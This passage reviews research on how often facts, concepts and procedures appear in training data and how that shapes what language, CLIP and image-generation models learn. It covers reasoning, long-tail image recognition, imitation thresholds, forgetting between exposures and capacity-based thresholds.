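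If models mostly recalled the answers to reasoning problems, the documents that most influence their responses should contain those answers. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this on two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate how much the probability of a given response would change if one training document had been given more or less weight in training. This avoids retraining the model without each document, which would take far too much compute.

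The researchers ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each model. The reasoning questions covered simple arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations. They looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
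|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers did find answers to individual steps in the sample, but in documents that ranked lower in influence. The influential documents tended to show how to do the calculation. For the larger model, every slope question had at least one document among its top 100 that gave the method in code or as a formula. A document that was influential for one slope question also tended to be influential for others with different numbers, while most factual questions depended on their own documents.

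The sample of 2.5 billion tokens was only a small part of the training data, so the most influential documents for reasoning may lie outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely because the documents they found were so clearly relevant. A bigger limitation on what the result means for frequency is that they used only types of problem that the models already got right at least 80% of the time. A model may apply a procedure generally once it has mastered it, but rely on memorised cases when it has only half learned the procedure, as GPT-J-6B may have done with multiplication.

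Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) also compared facts and reasoning in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*. They paired phrases from questions with related phrases from the answers and counted how often each pair appeared in the same document in the Pile. They then checked whether the Pythia models, which EleutherAI trained on that corpus, gave higher probabilities to answer phrases from more frequent pairs. On the quiz questions in TriviaQA, the rank correlation exceeded 0.35 and grew with model size. They found no significant correlation on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

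The GSM8K result is weak evidence about reasoning, because the Pythia models got under 5% of those problems right. The translation results are more informative. Models translated better from languages with more matching phrase pairs in the corpus, but the count for a particular pair did not significantly predict the probability a model assigned to that pair. Larger models also produced more phrase pairs that appeared nowhere in the corpus. So the amount of relevant text can predict how well a model performs a skill even when counts of individual items don't predict its specific outputs.

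Forecasting a skill from frequency therefore requires choosing what to count. How often people explain or demonstrate multiplication in the training data may be a better predictor of when a model learns to multiply than how often the number 23 occurs.

### How a skill becomes general

Tests of finished models can't show whether a skill starts out tied to frequent items and becomes general later. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore tracked how models learn to compare entities during training. For example, the models had to pick which of two countries has the larger area. A model can do this by comparing the areas, by picking the country that appeared more often in its training data, or by always picking the country in a certain position, such as the first one mentioned.

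The researchers trained models with 163 million parameters on two passes through about a billion tokens of ordinary text. Models this small don't learn the comparison from ordinary text alone, so some runs included sentences that stated correct comparisons. Every 200 steps, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted the language model's choices from three factors: the two countries' frequencies so far, their positions in the question and their true areas. They then removed each factor in turn and used how much the predictions worsened to measure how strongly the language model's choices followed that factor.

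With comparisons making up 0.1% of the data, the models went through three phases. At first they tended to name the more frequent country. This tendency peaked at step 200 and had faded by step 1,000. Next they favoured a position, and from about step 2,500 they increasingly chose by area. The early frequency phase was nearly identical whatever the share of comparisons, but the later phases were not:

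- With no comparisons or only 0.01%, the models stayed in the position phase until training ended at about 7,500 steps.
- With 1%, they skipped the position phase and began choosing by area within the first 1,000 steps.

The minimum share of training data these models needed to learn the task in the time they had was somewhere between 0.01% and 0.1%. Longer training might have been enough at 0.01%, so this range does not necessarily contain a fixed threshold.

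In natural text, country names roughly follow Zipf's law, and larger countries tend to appear more often (a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales), so frequency is a reasonable first guess at size. When the researchers selected text so that all countries appeared about equally often, the frequency phase became much weaker and the models learned to compare areas sooner. This is causal evidence that uneven frequencies produce the early shortcut and delay the skill, although the selected text also covered different topics.

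To check whether a model had simply memorised every comparison, the researchers left a random fifth of the country pairs out of the comparison sentences in one run, much as Huang and colleagues held back half of their modular additions. The model came to choose by area about as strongly on the 4,644 missing pairs as on the others, so it had learned something general. Frequency still had some effect late in training, as the models were more accurate when the right answer was the country mentioned more often.

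The same order appeared in OLMo-2, a family of much larger models trained on natural text with no added comparisons. Chan and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter model on nine comparisons, such as people's birth years and films' box-office takings, each asked in both directions. After 9 billion tokens, frequency was the strongest influence on the model's answers in 15 of the 18 versions. These included eight of the nine versions that asked for the smaller or earlier item. The more frequent item is usually the wrong answer to those, so the model was not just showing partial knowledge. On country area, the 32-billion-parameter model began to choose by true size after about 400 billion tokens and the 13-billion-parameter model after about 1 trillion. The models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters never did in about 4 trillion tokens of training.

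Accuracy alone would have been a misleading measure of this learning. The 13-billion-parameter model chose the right country 68% of the time after 17 billion tokens, 54% after 26 billion and 74% at the end of training. It probably scored well early on by naming familiar countries, which tend to be large, then did worse because it abandoned that shortcut before it could compare areas. A test with a 65% pass mark would have recorded the skill as acquired, lost and acquired again.

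## Do image models follow the same rule?

To recognise what a picture shows, a model has to learn a fact (which name goes with which kind of thing) and a skill (applying that name to photographs outside its training data). Most research on how training-data frequency affects this recognition uses CLIP, a type of model that OpenAI introduced in 2021.

CLIP trains on pictures with captions. One neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a second does the same for each caption. Training adjusts both networks so that, within a batch of pairs, each picture's numbers match those of its own caption better than those of the other captions. If s_ij is the similarity between picture i and caption j, the probability the model gives to the right caption for picture i is

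exp(s_ii / T) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / T)

where T sets how strongly the model favours the closest match. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, as it is for text, plus the same quantity for matching each caption to its picture.

A user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and CLIP assigns each photograph to the category whose caption matches it best. Researchers call this "zero-shot" recognition because the model needs no labelled examples from the test. Its training data may still have included thousands of captioned photos of goldfish, so a "zero-shot" category is not necessarily new to the model.

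### Accuracy and the number of pictures

Udandarao and colleagues tested how much zero-shot results for a concept depend on how often it appears in the training data. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 standard tests and counted the image-caption pairs that showed each one, using both the captions and image tags. The study covered five collections of 3 million to 400 million pairs and 34 models, including 10 CLIP models and 24 text-to-image models.

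Accuracy rose log-linearly with the count, much as Kandpal and colleagues had found for facts. The same pattern appeared when the researchers counted only captions or only images. The table shows the average accuracy of CLIP models of one design, with about 150 million parameters, on concepts with different numbers of matching pairs. The number in each collection's name is its approximate size in millions of pairs.

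| Training collection | 0 pairs | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 4.3% | 12.0% | 17.2% | 27.5% | 39.2% |
| CC-12M | 16.5% | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% |
| YFCC-15M | 20.8% | 25.1% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 46.0% |
| LAION-400M | 51.8% | 52.1% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 70.7% |

With CC-12M, each tenfold increase in pairs goes with about 10 more points of accuracy on average. Suppose that eggnog appears in 50 pairs and the model recognises it 30% of the time. If eggnog followed the average curve, the model would need 500 pairs to reach 40%, 5,000 to reach 50% and 50,000 to reach 60%. The researchers describe this pattern as needing exponentially more data for linear gains. If eggnog's share of web pictures stayed the same, the whole collection would have to grow from 12 million pairs to 12 billion to include 50,000 pairs with eggnog.

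The trend remained when the researchers included concepts with a count of zero, which they had left out of their main analysis. In CC-3M, the model did much worse on these concepts than on those with one to ten image-text pairs. In LAION-400M, it did about equally well on both groups. This may be because many of the concepts counted as zero do appear in the dataset, or because the model inferred what unfamiliar names refer to from related pictures.

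Frequent concepts are also more likely to have training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures. To check whether this explained the trend, Udandarao and colleagues took a version of LAION with 200 million pairs and removed the 50 million most similar to the tests. A model trained on the rest was much less accurate, but its accuracy still rose log-linearly with the count. They judged similarity using pictures from ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, so this control is probably weaker for the other tests.

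A second control used 30 million pairs of synthetic captions and synthetic pictures, and the trend appeared there too. This was a useful check because the real collections are not truly independent tests. They contain a similar mix of concepts, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 between their concept counts.

### "Let It Wag!"

The same researchers built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts and named it "Let It Wag!", after the long tail. Half of the concepts had fewer than 100 matching pairs in LAION-400M. The test contains 130,000 photographs, all from after January 2023 to reduce overlap with the training data.

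All 40 CLIP models tested did worse on these concepts than on ImageNet. The researchers describe the gap as up to 20 points, but in their full results it ranges from 11.5 to 36.8 points and exceeds 20 for 26 of the models.

Stronger models had smaller gaps between their accuracy on ImageNet and on the rare concepts in "Let It Wag!". Among the higher-capacity models, each extra point on ImageNet came with 1.58 extra points on "Let It Wag!". For example, the smallest model trained on the LAION-2B collection, with 151 million parameters, scored 66.6% on ImageNet and 41.8% on "Let It Wag!", a gap of 25 points. The largest, with 2.5 billion parameters, scored 80.1% and 63.5%, a gap of 17 points.

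The larger model's greater improvement on rare things may not be specific to them, because the smaller model had more room to improve there. The larger model made 40% fewer errors on ImageNet and 37% fewer on "Let It Wag!", a similar proportion. In the LAION-400M results, a model with 428 million parameters beat one with 151 million by about 12 points in every band of counts from 1–10 to 1,000–10,000, so greater size raised the whole curve without changing its slope much. Udandarao and colleagues list the effect of model size on the slope as an open question, and these figures don't settle it, because the larger model also divides each picture into finer pieces.

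Rare concepts may also be harder to recognise. "Let It Wag!" includes Cassin's finch, the western scrub jay and the Airbus A310, all of which have close lookalikes. ImageNet has lookalikes too, such as its many dog breeds, but neither control tests whether lookalikes make rare concepts harder to recognise.

### What would more pictures do?

The log-linear curve compares different concepts, so it doesn't show what would happen if developers added pictures of one of them. If rare concepts are harder to learn, adding pictures would help less than the curve implies. The curve is also a smooth average, which may hide sudden jumps if each concept becomes recognisable at its own threshold.

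The curve is consistent with models being able to generalise. In the table above, models of the same design get 17% accuracy on concepts with 10 to 100 pairs when trained on CC-3M and 57% when trained on LAION-400M, even though these concepts make up a much smaller share of LAION-400M. Undercounting may explain part of the difference, but the LAION-400M model has probably also learned a lot from pictures of other things.

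*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) supports this explanation. The paper reports that CLIP's accuracy depends less on a category's frequency than ordinary image classifiers' accuracy does, and that this dependence weakens as the training set grows. Pictures of things outside the tested categories helped CLIP, as did more descriptive captions.

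CLIP is less biased towards common categories partly because, during training, it chooses only among the captions in the current batch, which leaves out many of those categories. An ordinary classifier chooses among all the categories at every training step, so it learns to favour the common ones. When Wen and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier to choose from a random subset of categories at each step, its bias fell to about the level of a CLIP model trained on simple captions.

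A Google DeepMind study gives more direct evidence on adding data. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, trained CLIP-like models on 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion image-text pairs. The smaller collections were random samples of the largest. Every model trained on 100 billion examples in total, so pairs in the smaller collections were repeated during training. The table gives accuracy for their largest model.

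| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 74.4% | 75.1% |
| Naming landmarks | 51.9% | 59.9% | 61.2% |
| Guessing where a household photo was taken | 35.4% | 40.9% | 46.3% |

On ImageNet, the second tenfold increase added less than one point, though it gave the model about ten times as many different pictures of each concept. On household photographs from around the world, each increase added about 5.5 points. Wang and colleagues attribute such gains partly to rare cultural concepts, which appear often enough only in very large collections. The gains did not appear on every test of cultural diversity, and the last increase helped little with landmarks.

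The samples were random and the training runs equally long, so each concept had about the same number of exposures in all three cases, and only the number of distinct pictures changed. Forecasting for rare visual concepts therefore requires counting distinct pictures as well as exposures.

### New combinations of familiar things

Generalisation can also mean recognising familiar things in a new combination. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether CLIP could find the right picture for a caption, or caption for a picture, in such cases. They selected test items whose objects all appeared in the training collection, but never all together. CLIP found pictures about as well for these items as for familiar combinations, but was slightly worse at finding captions.

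The frequencies of the single objects predicted whether it would succeed. The researchers combined the counts with a geometric mean,

f_avg = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n)

which gives rare objects a lot of weight. A combination of an object with 100 pictures and one with a million has a mean of 10,000, the same as two objects with 10,000 each. An ordinary average would be about 500,000. The formula fits the idea that the model must recognise each object separately, so that its chance of success is the product of its chances on the single objects.

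This is good evidence that CLIP can handle combinations it was not trained on, but weaker evidence that it handles them fully. An answer counted as correct if it was among the model's top ten, and recognising one distinctive object may often be enough for that. In items with three or more objects, some pairs of objects may also have appeared together in the training data.

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that unusual company does make an object harder to recognise. They measured how unusual a pair is by its pointwise mutual information:

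PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the probability that both words appear in a caption, and the denominator is what that probability would be if the words occurred independently. For example, if each word appears in 1% of captions, both would appear together in 0.01% by chance. This measure separates how rare a pair is from how rare its individual words are.

The researchers generated 200,000 pictures, each showing an object from ImageNet with something else, and asked CLIP to name the ImageNet object. Accuracy was 14 points higher for the 5% of pictures with the most expected pairs than for the 5% with the least expected. This gap was only slightly smaller for the largest of the four models tested (13.4 points) than for the smallest (14.8 points).

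An image generator might draw unusual pairs badly, which would exaggerate the effect. Qu and Xie therefore also pasted small pictures of other objects into real photographs and found a 10-point gap. Training on such edited photographs reduced this gap to 1 point but made little difference on the generated pictures. The effect also appeared in LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures and uses CLIP as its image encoder.

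The two studies are compatible. CLIP can recognise new combinations of objects, but it is more reliable when the objects usually appear together. Counts of single objects are therefore useful for predicting its performance, but they will overestimate it for unusual combinations.

### How many pictures does a generator need?

Text-to-image models also do better on frequent concepts. Udandarao and colleagues found log-linear trends in automatic scores of picture quality, but existing human ratings were inconsistent. They therefore ran a small study using Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, to make portraits of 360 public figures, which six people judged. The portraits' accuracy rose log-linearly with the number of training captions that named the person.

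In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) looked for the number of training pictures at which the same family of models starts to imitate a face or an artist's style. Testing this directly would mean training many models on different numbers of pictures, which they estimate could cost $10 million for a single concept, so they used existing models and compared people and artists with different numbers of pictures in the training data.

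They chose 400 names for each of four groups and estimated how many training pictures showed each person or style, because only about 60% of the pictures with a name in the caption showed what the name referred to. They then generated 1,000 pictures per name and measured how closely these resembled the training pictures. They sorted the names by estimated count and used a statistical method to find the first point at which the average resemblance changed markedly. They call this point the imitation threshold.

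| Stable Diffusion version | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
| 2.1 | 527 | 369 | 185 | 241 |

The researchers give a threshold range of 200 to 600 pictures, though two of their thresholds for classical artists are lower. People's judgements of how closely images resembled celebrities correlated with the automatic scores at 0.85, so the scores do seem to measure resemblance.

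The exceptions show how a count can be misleading. The actress Thandiwe Newton had only 172 pictures under that name, but the model imitated her well because another 12,177 were under the spelling "Thandie". Cacee Cobb had 706 pictures, well over the threshold, but the model imitated her badly. She was alone in only six of them, so the model probably had trouble learning which face the name belonged to.

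These thresholds don't prove that imitation starts suddenly, because the statistical method divides the names into groups with different averages and could find a dividing point on a gradual rise too. The log-linear trend in the portrait study suggests that the rise may be gradual. The thresholds also depend on the assumption that two people with equal counts are equally easy to learn. The gap between politicians and celebrities shows that this isn't true across groups, and the researchers suggest that the gap exists because politicians more often appear alone. An imitation threshold also differs from a threshold frequency because it doesn't show what a model would learn from more passes through the same pictures.

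### Later vision-language models

Current vision-language models combine an image encoder with a large language model to answer questions about pictures. *WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these models can name what a picture shows, using 3,500 questions about subjects including animals, landmarks and logos. If the picture shows a Bichon Frise, "dog" doesn't count as correct. In January 2026, the top scores were 47.4% for Gemini 3 Pro and 46.3% for Kimi K2.5.

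Zhou and colleagues had removed the questions that all five of their trial models got right and thinned out the other easy ones, so these scores don't measure how much of the visual world the models can recognize. They also ranked the names by frequency in a word list built for CLIP training. The questions that most trial models got right were mostly about common names, while those that none got right tended to be about rarer ones. The researchers had people check that the pictures in the hardest questions were clear. The word list is only a proxy for what these models trained on, but frequency evidently still matters in models much stronger than the original CLIP.

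A model that has learned a fact can still answer a question about a picture wrongly because it misidentifies the subject. In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested four reasoning models on questions about people, places and other things shown in pictures. On average, 76% of the errors came from misidentifying the subject. When the researchers replaced the picture with the subject's name, the models correctly answered 85% of the questions they had missed this way. Given the name, then, the models could answer about two thirds of all the questions they had missed.

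Some of these are failures of recall, like those Calderon and colleagues found for facts in text. Min and colleagues chose pictures that a model identified in only some attempts, then inserted a sentence into its reasoning just before its first wrong guess. When the sentence gave a distinctive visual clue, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter in paintings, accuracy rose by 13.3 points, compared with 2.1 points for a general description of the picture. The clues came from a stronger model that had been given the answer, so the gain shows what a model can recall with help and may not reflect what it would find alone.

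The study did not count training examples, but its results suggest that forecasters need separate counts for text and pictures. A model trained on thousands of documents about a building may still fail to recognise a photograph of it, so the number of those documents would poorly predict that skill.

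## When in training does a fact take hold?

Chang and colleagues added their invented passages to the training of partly trained OLMo models and checked the probability of the right answers after every step. Each step used a batch of about 4 million tokens. They showed the models 40 of the 120 passages once. Another 40 appeared ten times in the same words, 100 steps apart, and the last 40 appeared ten times with new wording each time. Training then continued on ordinary text so the researchers could see how much the models kept.

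### Gain and decay

Each exposure raised the probability of the right answer almost immediately. The probability peaked within about 50 steps and then fell, and the next exposure added to what remained of the gain. The first exposure had the largest effect, and later ones each added about the same amount on a logarithmic scale. A model that had already seen 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from an exposure than one that had seen 170 billion, so long training doesn't seem to make a model learn new facts faster.

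Forgetting was fast at first and then slowed. The share of the gain that remained t steps after the last peak roughly followed

R(t) = 1 − a × log₁₀ t

The constant a is the share of the gain lost with each tenfold increase in t. It ranged from 0.14 to 0.26 for the 7-billion-parameter model. It was 0.23 for the copy that had seen 500 billion tokens, when the passages were reworded and the test paraphrased them. At that rate, the copy would keep 54% of its gain after 100 steps and 31% after 1,000. If the trend continued, the gain would be gone after about 22,000 steps, or 90 billion tokens.

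Chang and colleagues conclude that a model can't learn a fact if its exposures are too far apart, because the gain from each exposure disappears before the next one. In this case the limit would be about 90 billion tokens between exposures.

A made-up example shows the effect of spacing between exposures. The right answer starts with a probability of 0.1%. Each exposure multiplies the probability by 1.65 (which adds 0.5 to its natural logarithm), and each gain fades separately along the curve above with a = 0.23. The table shows where the probability settles, measured just before each new exposure.

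| Steps between exposures | Sum of what remains of all past gains | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | up to 22 gains | passes 50% after about 50 exposures |
| 1,000 | 2.0 gains | 0.27% |
| 10,000 | 0.09 gains | 0.105% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

A model can learn a fact from 50 exposures if they come every 100 steps, but no number is enough if they come every 1,000. Total forgetting takes 22 times as long as that 1,000-step gap, but the model gains too little from each exposure to learn the fact. The real threshold frequency therefore depends on both how much a model gains from each exposure and how fast it forgets. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each one than the 1-billion-parameter model.

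The estimate of 90 billion tokens is very uncertain. It equals about 22,000 training steps, but Chang and colleagues tracked forgetting for only about 1,500. Their other estimates for the same model range from about 70 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens, depending on the stage of training, the wording and the test. When they made the batches 16 times smaller, the range fell to between 2 and 9 billion tokens, largely because each step then covered one-sixteenth as much text. A threshold frequency measured under one training recipe may therefore not apply to another.

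Each invented fact also appeared at most ten times in training, so the experiment couldn't show whether a fact that appears hundreds of times over a long period fades more slowly. The researchers expect the true threshold to vary between facts, partly because related facts in the corpus may help.

### How many exposures are enough?

*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* covers much larger numbers of exposures. The researchers trained models with 360 million parameters and varied how often each invented fact appeared. They stated the facts in documents of about 20 tokens, worded in many different ways, and tested the models with four-choice questions in the same language, since exposures in another language barely helped. In English, accuracy rose from 34% with no exposures to about 96%, increasing quickly up to about 300 exposures and levelling off near 1,000.

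Real facts appear to need far more. BLOOM-176B, a model almost 500 times larger, got only a little over 55% of Kandpal and colleagues' questions right even with about 10,000 relevant documents. The cross-lingual study suggests that overcounting in natural text may be why.

Overcounting can explain only part of the difference. If a third of the documents state the fact, as in Kandpal and colleagues' sample, 10,000 documents provide about 3,300 real exposures, still over three times the number at which the small models levelled off. The tests also differed, since choosing among four answers is easier than producing one. In addition, a 20-token document about a single fact is probably easier to learn from than a passing mention in a long article.

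The spacing between exposures may matter too. Models of this size trained on about 7.2 billion tokens, so a fact with 1,000 exposures came up about once every 7 million tokens, and even one with 20 exposures came up every 360 million. Many long-tail facts appear much less often than that, which leaves more time to forget them. Because the training runs were equally long, facts with more exposures also had shorter gaps, so the curve can't be used to separate the effect of spacing from that of the number of exposures. Assuming that a fact would also need 1,000 exposures in a run of many trillions of tokens is therefore risky.

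Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information a model can store in total. They trained GPT-2 models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on artificial biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people, then calculated how many bits about those people each model had learned. One bit distinguishes two equally likely options, so identifying the right university among 300 equally likely ones takes about 8.2 bits.

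When each fact had 1,000 exposures, the models could store about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 exposures, they could store about 1 bit per parameter. At these rates, one person's university takes about four parameters to store after 1,000 exposures and about eight after 100. A model with a billion parameters could store about 240 million such facts in the first case and 120 million in the second.

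The value of 2 bits may not be universal, since *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter for similar models. Ten times as many exposures only doubled the amount stored, a result that is more useful for predicting what a model learns. But every fact in a given run had the same number of exposures, so these measurements don't show how a model divides its capacity between common and rare facts.

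### A plateau before the first facts

Exposures to a fact may do very little early in training. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained a small model, with 44 million non-embedding parameters, on similar biographies. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, and the tests used wordings the model had not seen for that person.

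The model first learned which answers were common overall, such as which cities many people came from. Its score then plateaued for a long time at the level expected from knowing these patterns but nothing about any individual. It began to connect particular people with their own birthplaces and employers only after this plateau. The plateau's length was nearly proportional to the number of people. Doubling that number halved how often each person appeared and made the plateau about twice as long.

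The researchers trace the plateau to attention, the part of the network that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. To predict that James Frida Zhu was born in Shanghai, the model has to use the name. If it attends mainly to other words, little of the correction after a wrong prediction reaches the name. The model gradually attended more to names during the plateau. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had finished the plateau, the new model had no plateau.

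These attention patterns work for everyone in the data, so frequent facts can help a model start learning rare ones. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by making some people appear more often than others, following a power law. The plateau was shortest when the exponent was between −0.6 and −0.8, a less uneven distribution than that of English words, which has an exponent of −1. With steeper curves the plateau lengthened again, probably because the model overfitted to a few very common people.

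After the plateau, uneven frequencies became a disadvantage, because the model took longest to learn about the people who appeared least often. Training on a small group first and then on everyone equally gave better results. So how soon a model learns a rare fact depends partly on how common other facts are, which a count of that fact alone doesn't measure.

Chang and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain amount of training before it can acquire facts reliably, and that smaller models may need more. The models they tested had probably passed that point for most kinds of facts, since all had been trained on more than 160 billion tokens. The exception may be the earliest copy of their 1-billion-parameter model, whose responses to new facts were much less stable than the later copies'.

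Zucchet and colleagues studied only one kind of text. They speculate that a model trained on natural text goes through a similar plateau on each task that needs a new circuit.

### Predicting the date from word counts

In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) tested whether counts made in advance can still predict when a model learns a particular fact, despite these complications. The test used three sizes of Pythia and compared the probability of the right answer with that of one wrong alternative. Picozzi counted a fact as acquired once the model's preference for the right answer exceeded a fixed threshold and stayed above it at every later checkpoint.

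The forecasts used n-gram statistics calculated from the training corpus before looking at any model. These statistics compared how often each of the two answers occurred overall, after the preceding token, and after the preceding two tokens. For each model size, Picozzi used one set of facts to fit a formula that turned the statistics into a forecast, then applied it unchanged to new facts.

The table compares the forecast errors with those of a baseline that predicts the same acquisition time for every fact. Errors are in doublings of training steps, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of two. The equivalent factors are in brackets.

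| Model | New facts | Error of n-gram forecast | Error of constant-time baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 180 | 0.77 (1.7×) | 1.04 (2.1×) |
| Pythia-160M | 180 | 0.95 (1.9×) | 2.20 (4.6×) |
| Pythia-410M | 300 | 0.96 (1.9×) | 0.98 (2.0×) |

The forecast's advantage over the baseline is modest at 70 million parameters, large at 160 million and negligible at 410 million. The large advantage at 160 million mostly reflects a poor baseline, since the forecast's own error was about the same as at 410 million. The set of facts was also different for the largest model, so the change from 160 million to 410 million parameters may have little to do with size.

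The forecasts did better on other measures. They explained 78% to 79% of the variation in how strongly the models preferred the right answers over the course of training, and correctly predicted whether a model had acquired a fact 79% to 85% of the time. Word counts therefore seem more useful for predicting how well a model has learned a fact than exactly when it will pass a test. The test was fairly easy, because a model only had to prefer the right answer to one alternative.

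In the two smaller models, the overall frequency of the answers mattered most early in training, but the two- and three-token statistics mattered most by the end. Similarly, Chan and colleagues' models first chose the country mentioned more often and only later compared areas.

Picozzi also compared the two smaller models at equal loss instead of equal training steps. The number of facts they had acquired then differed by a median of 2.1 out of 300, about a third of the difference at equal steps. Measuring progress by loss rather than steps might therefore make forecasts transfer better from one model size to another.

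A forecast based only on the number of exposures would sometimes be wrong about when a model learns a fact, even if the count were perfect. In a further experiment with artificial languages, Picozzi varied how many words a model had to combine to identify the right answer, but kept the number of exposures the same. Facts that required combining more words took 1.75 to 2.86 times as many training steps to learn, across three model designs and two languages.

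### Adding facts to a finished model

Developers sometimes update a model by continuing its pretraining on new documents. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) used this method to test whether a model learns new facts more easily about entities that already appeared often in its training data. They chose 100 people and places, some common in OLMo's original training data and some rare, and collected about 9,000 recent versions of Wikipedia pages about them. They then trained OLMo and two Llama models on these pages and tested the models after every pass, with ten questions per entity.

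The loss fell steadily, but knowledge did not accumulate steadily. Models repeatedly learned and forgot facts about frequent entities, and the little they learned about rare ones was soon lost. Mousavi and colleagues conclude that an entity's earlier frequency was the strongest predictor of both learning and retention.

Their average scores make the difference in learning look smaller. The table gives the score before the new training and at the best checkpoint. The score is the share of the words in the correct answers that also appeared in the model's answers.

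| Model | Frequent entities | Rare entities |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 49% → 56% | 33% → 42% |
| Llama 8B | 60% → 63% | 44% → 47% |
| Llama 1B | 38% → 50% | 22% → 33% |

Frequent and rare entities gained about the same number of points on average, but the researchers counted an entity as learned only when its score reached 60%, and frequent entities started much closer to that mark. Earlier frequency clearly predicts which entities pass the test, but these averages don't show that new training teaches a model more about frequent entities. Rare entities may also have had fewer mentions in the new documents, because the researchers chose the pages that mentioned each entity most, and rare entities have fewer pages that mention them often.

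More repetition did not make the knowledge last. When the researchers trained the smallest model for 100 passes on just the 100 main pages, its recall peaked between the third and fifth passes and then collapsed, though the loss never rose again. When Zucchet and colleagues trained their model on new people, its knowledge of the original people similarly collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Its attention patterns hardly changed, so the new facts were probably overwriting old ones in the layers that store them.

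Mixing old biographies into the new training reduced the final loss of knowledge but did not prevent the initial drop. Ordinary pretraining mixes topics throughout, so common facts recur before the model can forget them completely. Rare facts recur only after much longer stretches of other text, which gives the model more time to forget them.

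## Why do larger models learn rarer things?

Models of every size forget between exposures, yet larger models retain more rare facts. One possible reason is that a small model uses up its capacity on common material. Another is interference, in which learning common material may overwrite what a small model has just learned about rare material. Both explanations predict that the minimum frequency needed to learn a fact falls as models grow.

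### Limited capacity

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, worked out the best way for a model to divide its capacity. They compare this to packing a knapsack by starting with the items worth the most for their size.

Suppose a share f of all predictions in the corpus depends on one fact. If loss is measured in bits, storing one more bit about the fact improves each of those predictions by one bit, so the average loss falls by f. Storing an eight-bit fact lowers the loss by 8f but takes eight bits of capacity. The reduction per bit is still f, so in this theory the length of a fact doesn't affect whether it is worth storing.

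The model could use the same bit for the rest of the text instead. After long training, the loss on that text is about A/N^α above its floor. The saving from a little more capacity is the steepness of this curve, which is

αA / N^(1+α)

Each extra bit saves less in a larger model, because that model has already learned the patterns that save the most. An ideal model learns the fact only if f exceeds this saving, so the threshold frequency follows

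f_threshold ∝ 1 / N^(1+α)

Rearranging this gives the critical model size for a fact of frequency f:

N_critical ∝ (1/f)^(1/(1+α))

On the web text in the study, α was about 0.283, so the predicted exponent is 1.283. A tenfold larger model should then have a threshold about 19 times lower. Dividing the remaining error among ten times as many parameters lowers the threshold by a factor of 10, and the smaller remaining error lowers it by a further factor of 1.9 (10^0.283). In an experiment, Gu and colleagues measured an exponent of 1.152.

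| Exponent | A tenfold larger model learns facts that are | A fact ten times rarer needs a model that is |
|---|---|---|
| 1.283 (predicted) | 19 times rarer | 6.0 times larger |
| 1.152 (measured) | 14 times rarer | 7.4 times larger |

The theory also predicts sudden jumps in how many facts models learn as they get larger. If many facts are equally common, they all become worth storing at the same model size, so a model may learn most of them when a slightly smaller one learns none. If the training data contains only these facts, there is no jump, because the model has no better use for its capacity and stores as many as fit. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that the amount of knowledge a model stores grows in proportion to its size.

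### Biographies mixed with web text

To test the theory, Gu and colleagues trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on web pages mixed with biographies of invented people. Each biography gave five facts, and its wording changed each time it appeared. The models had to complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is". Guessing would get 0.44% of the answers right.

The table shows results for a 70-million-parameter model and 320,000 biographies. The five facts come to about 46 bits per person, so at 2 bits per parameter, the facts for everyone would fill only about a tenth of the model's capacity.

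| Biographies' share of the training text | Training tokens | Exposures to each biography | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 billion | about 400 | 87.1% |
| 40% | 32 billion | about 400 | 39.7% |
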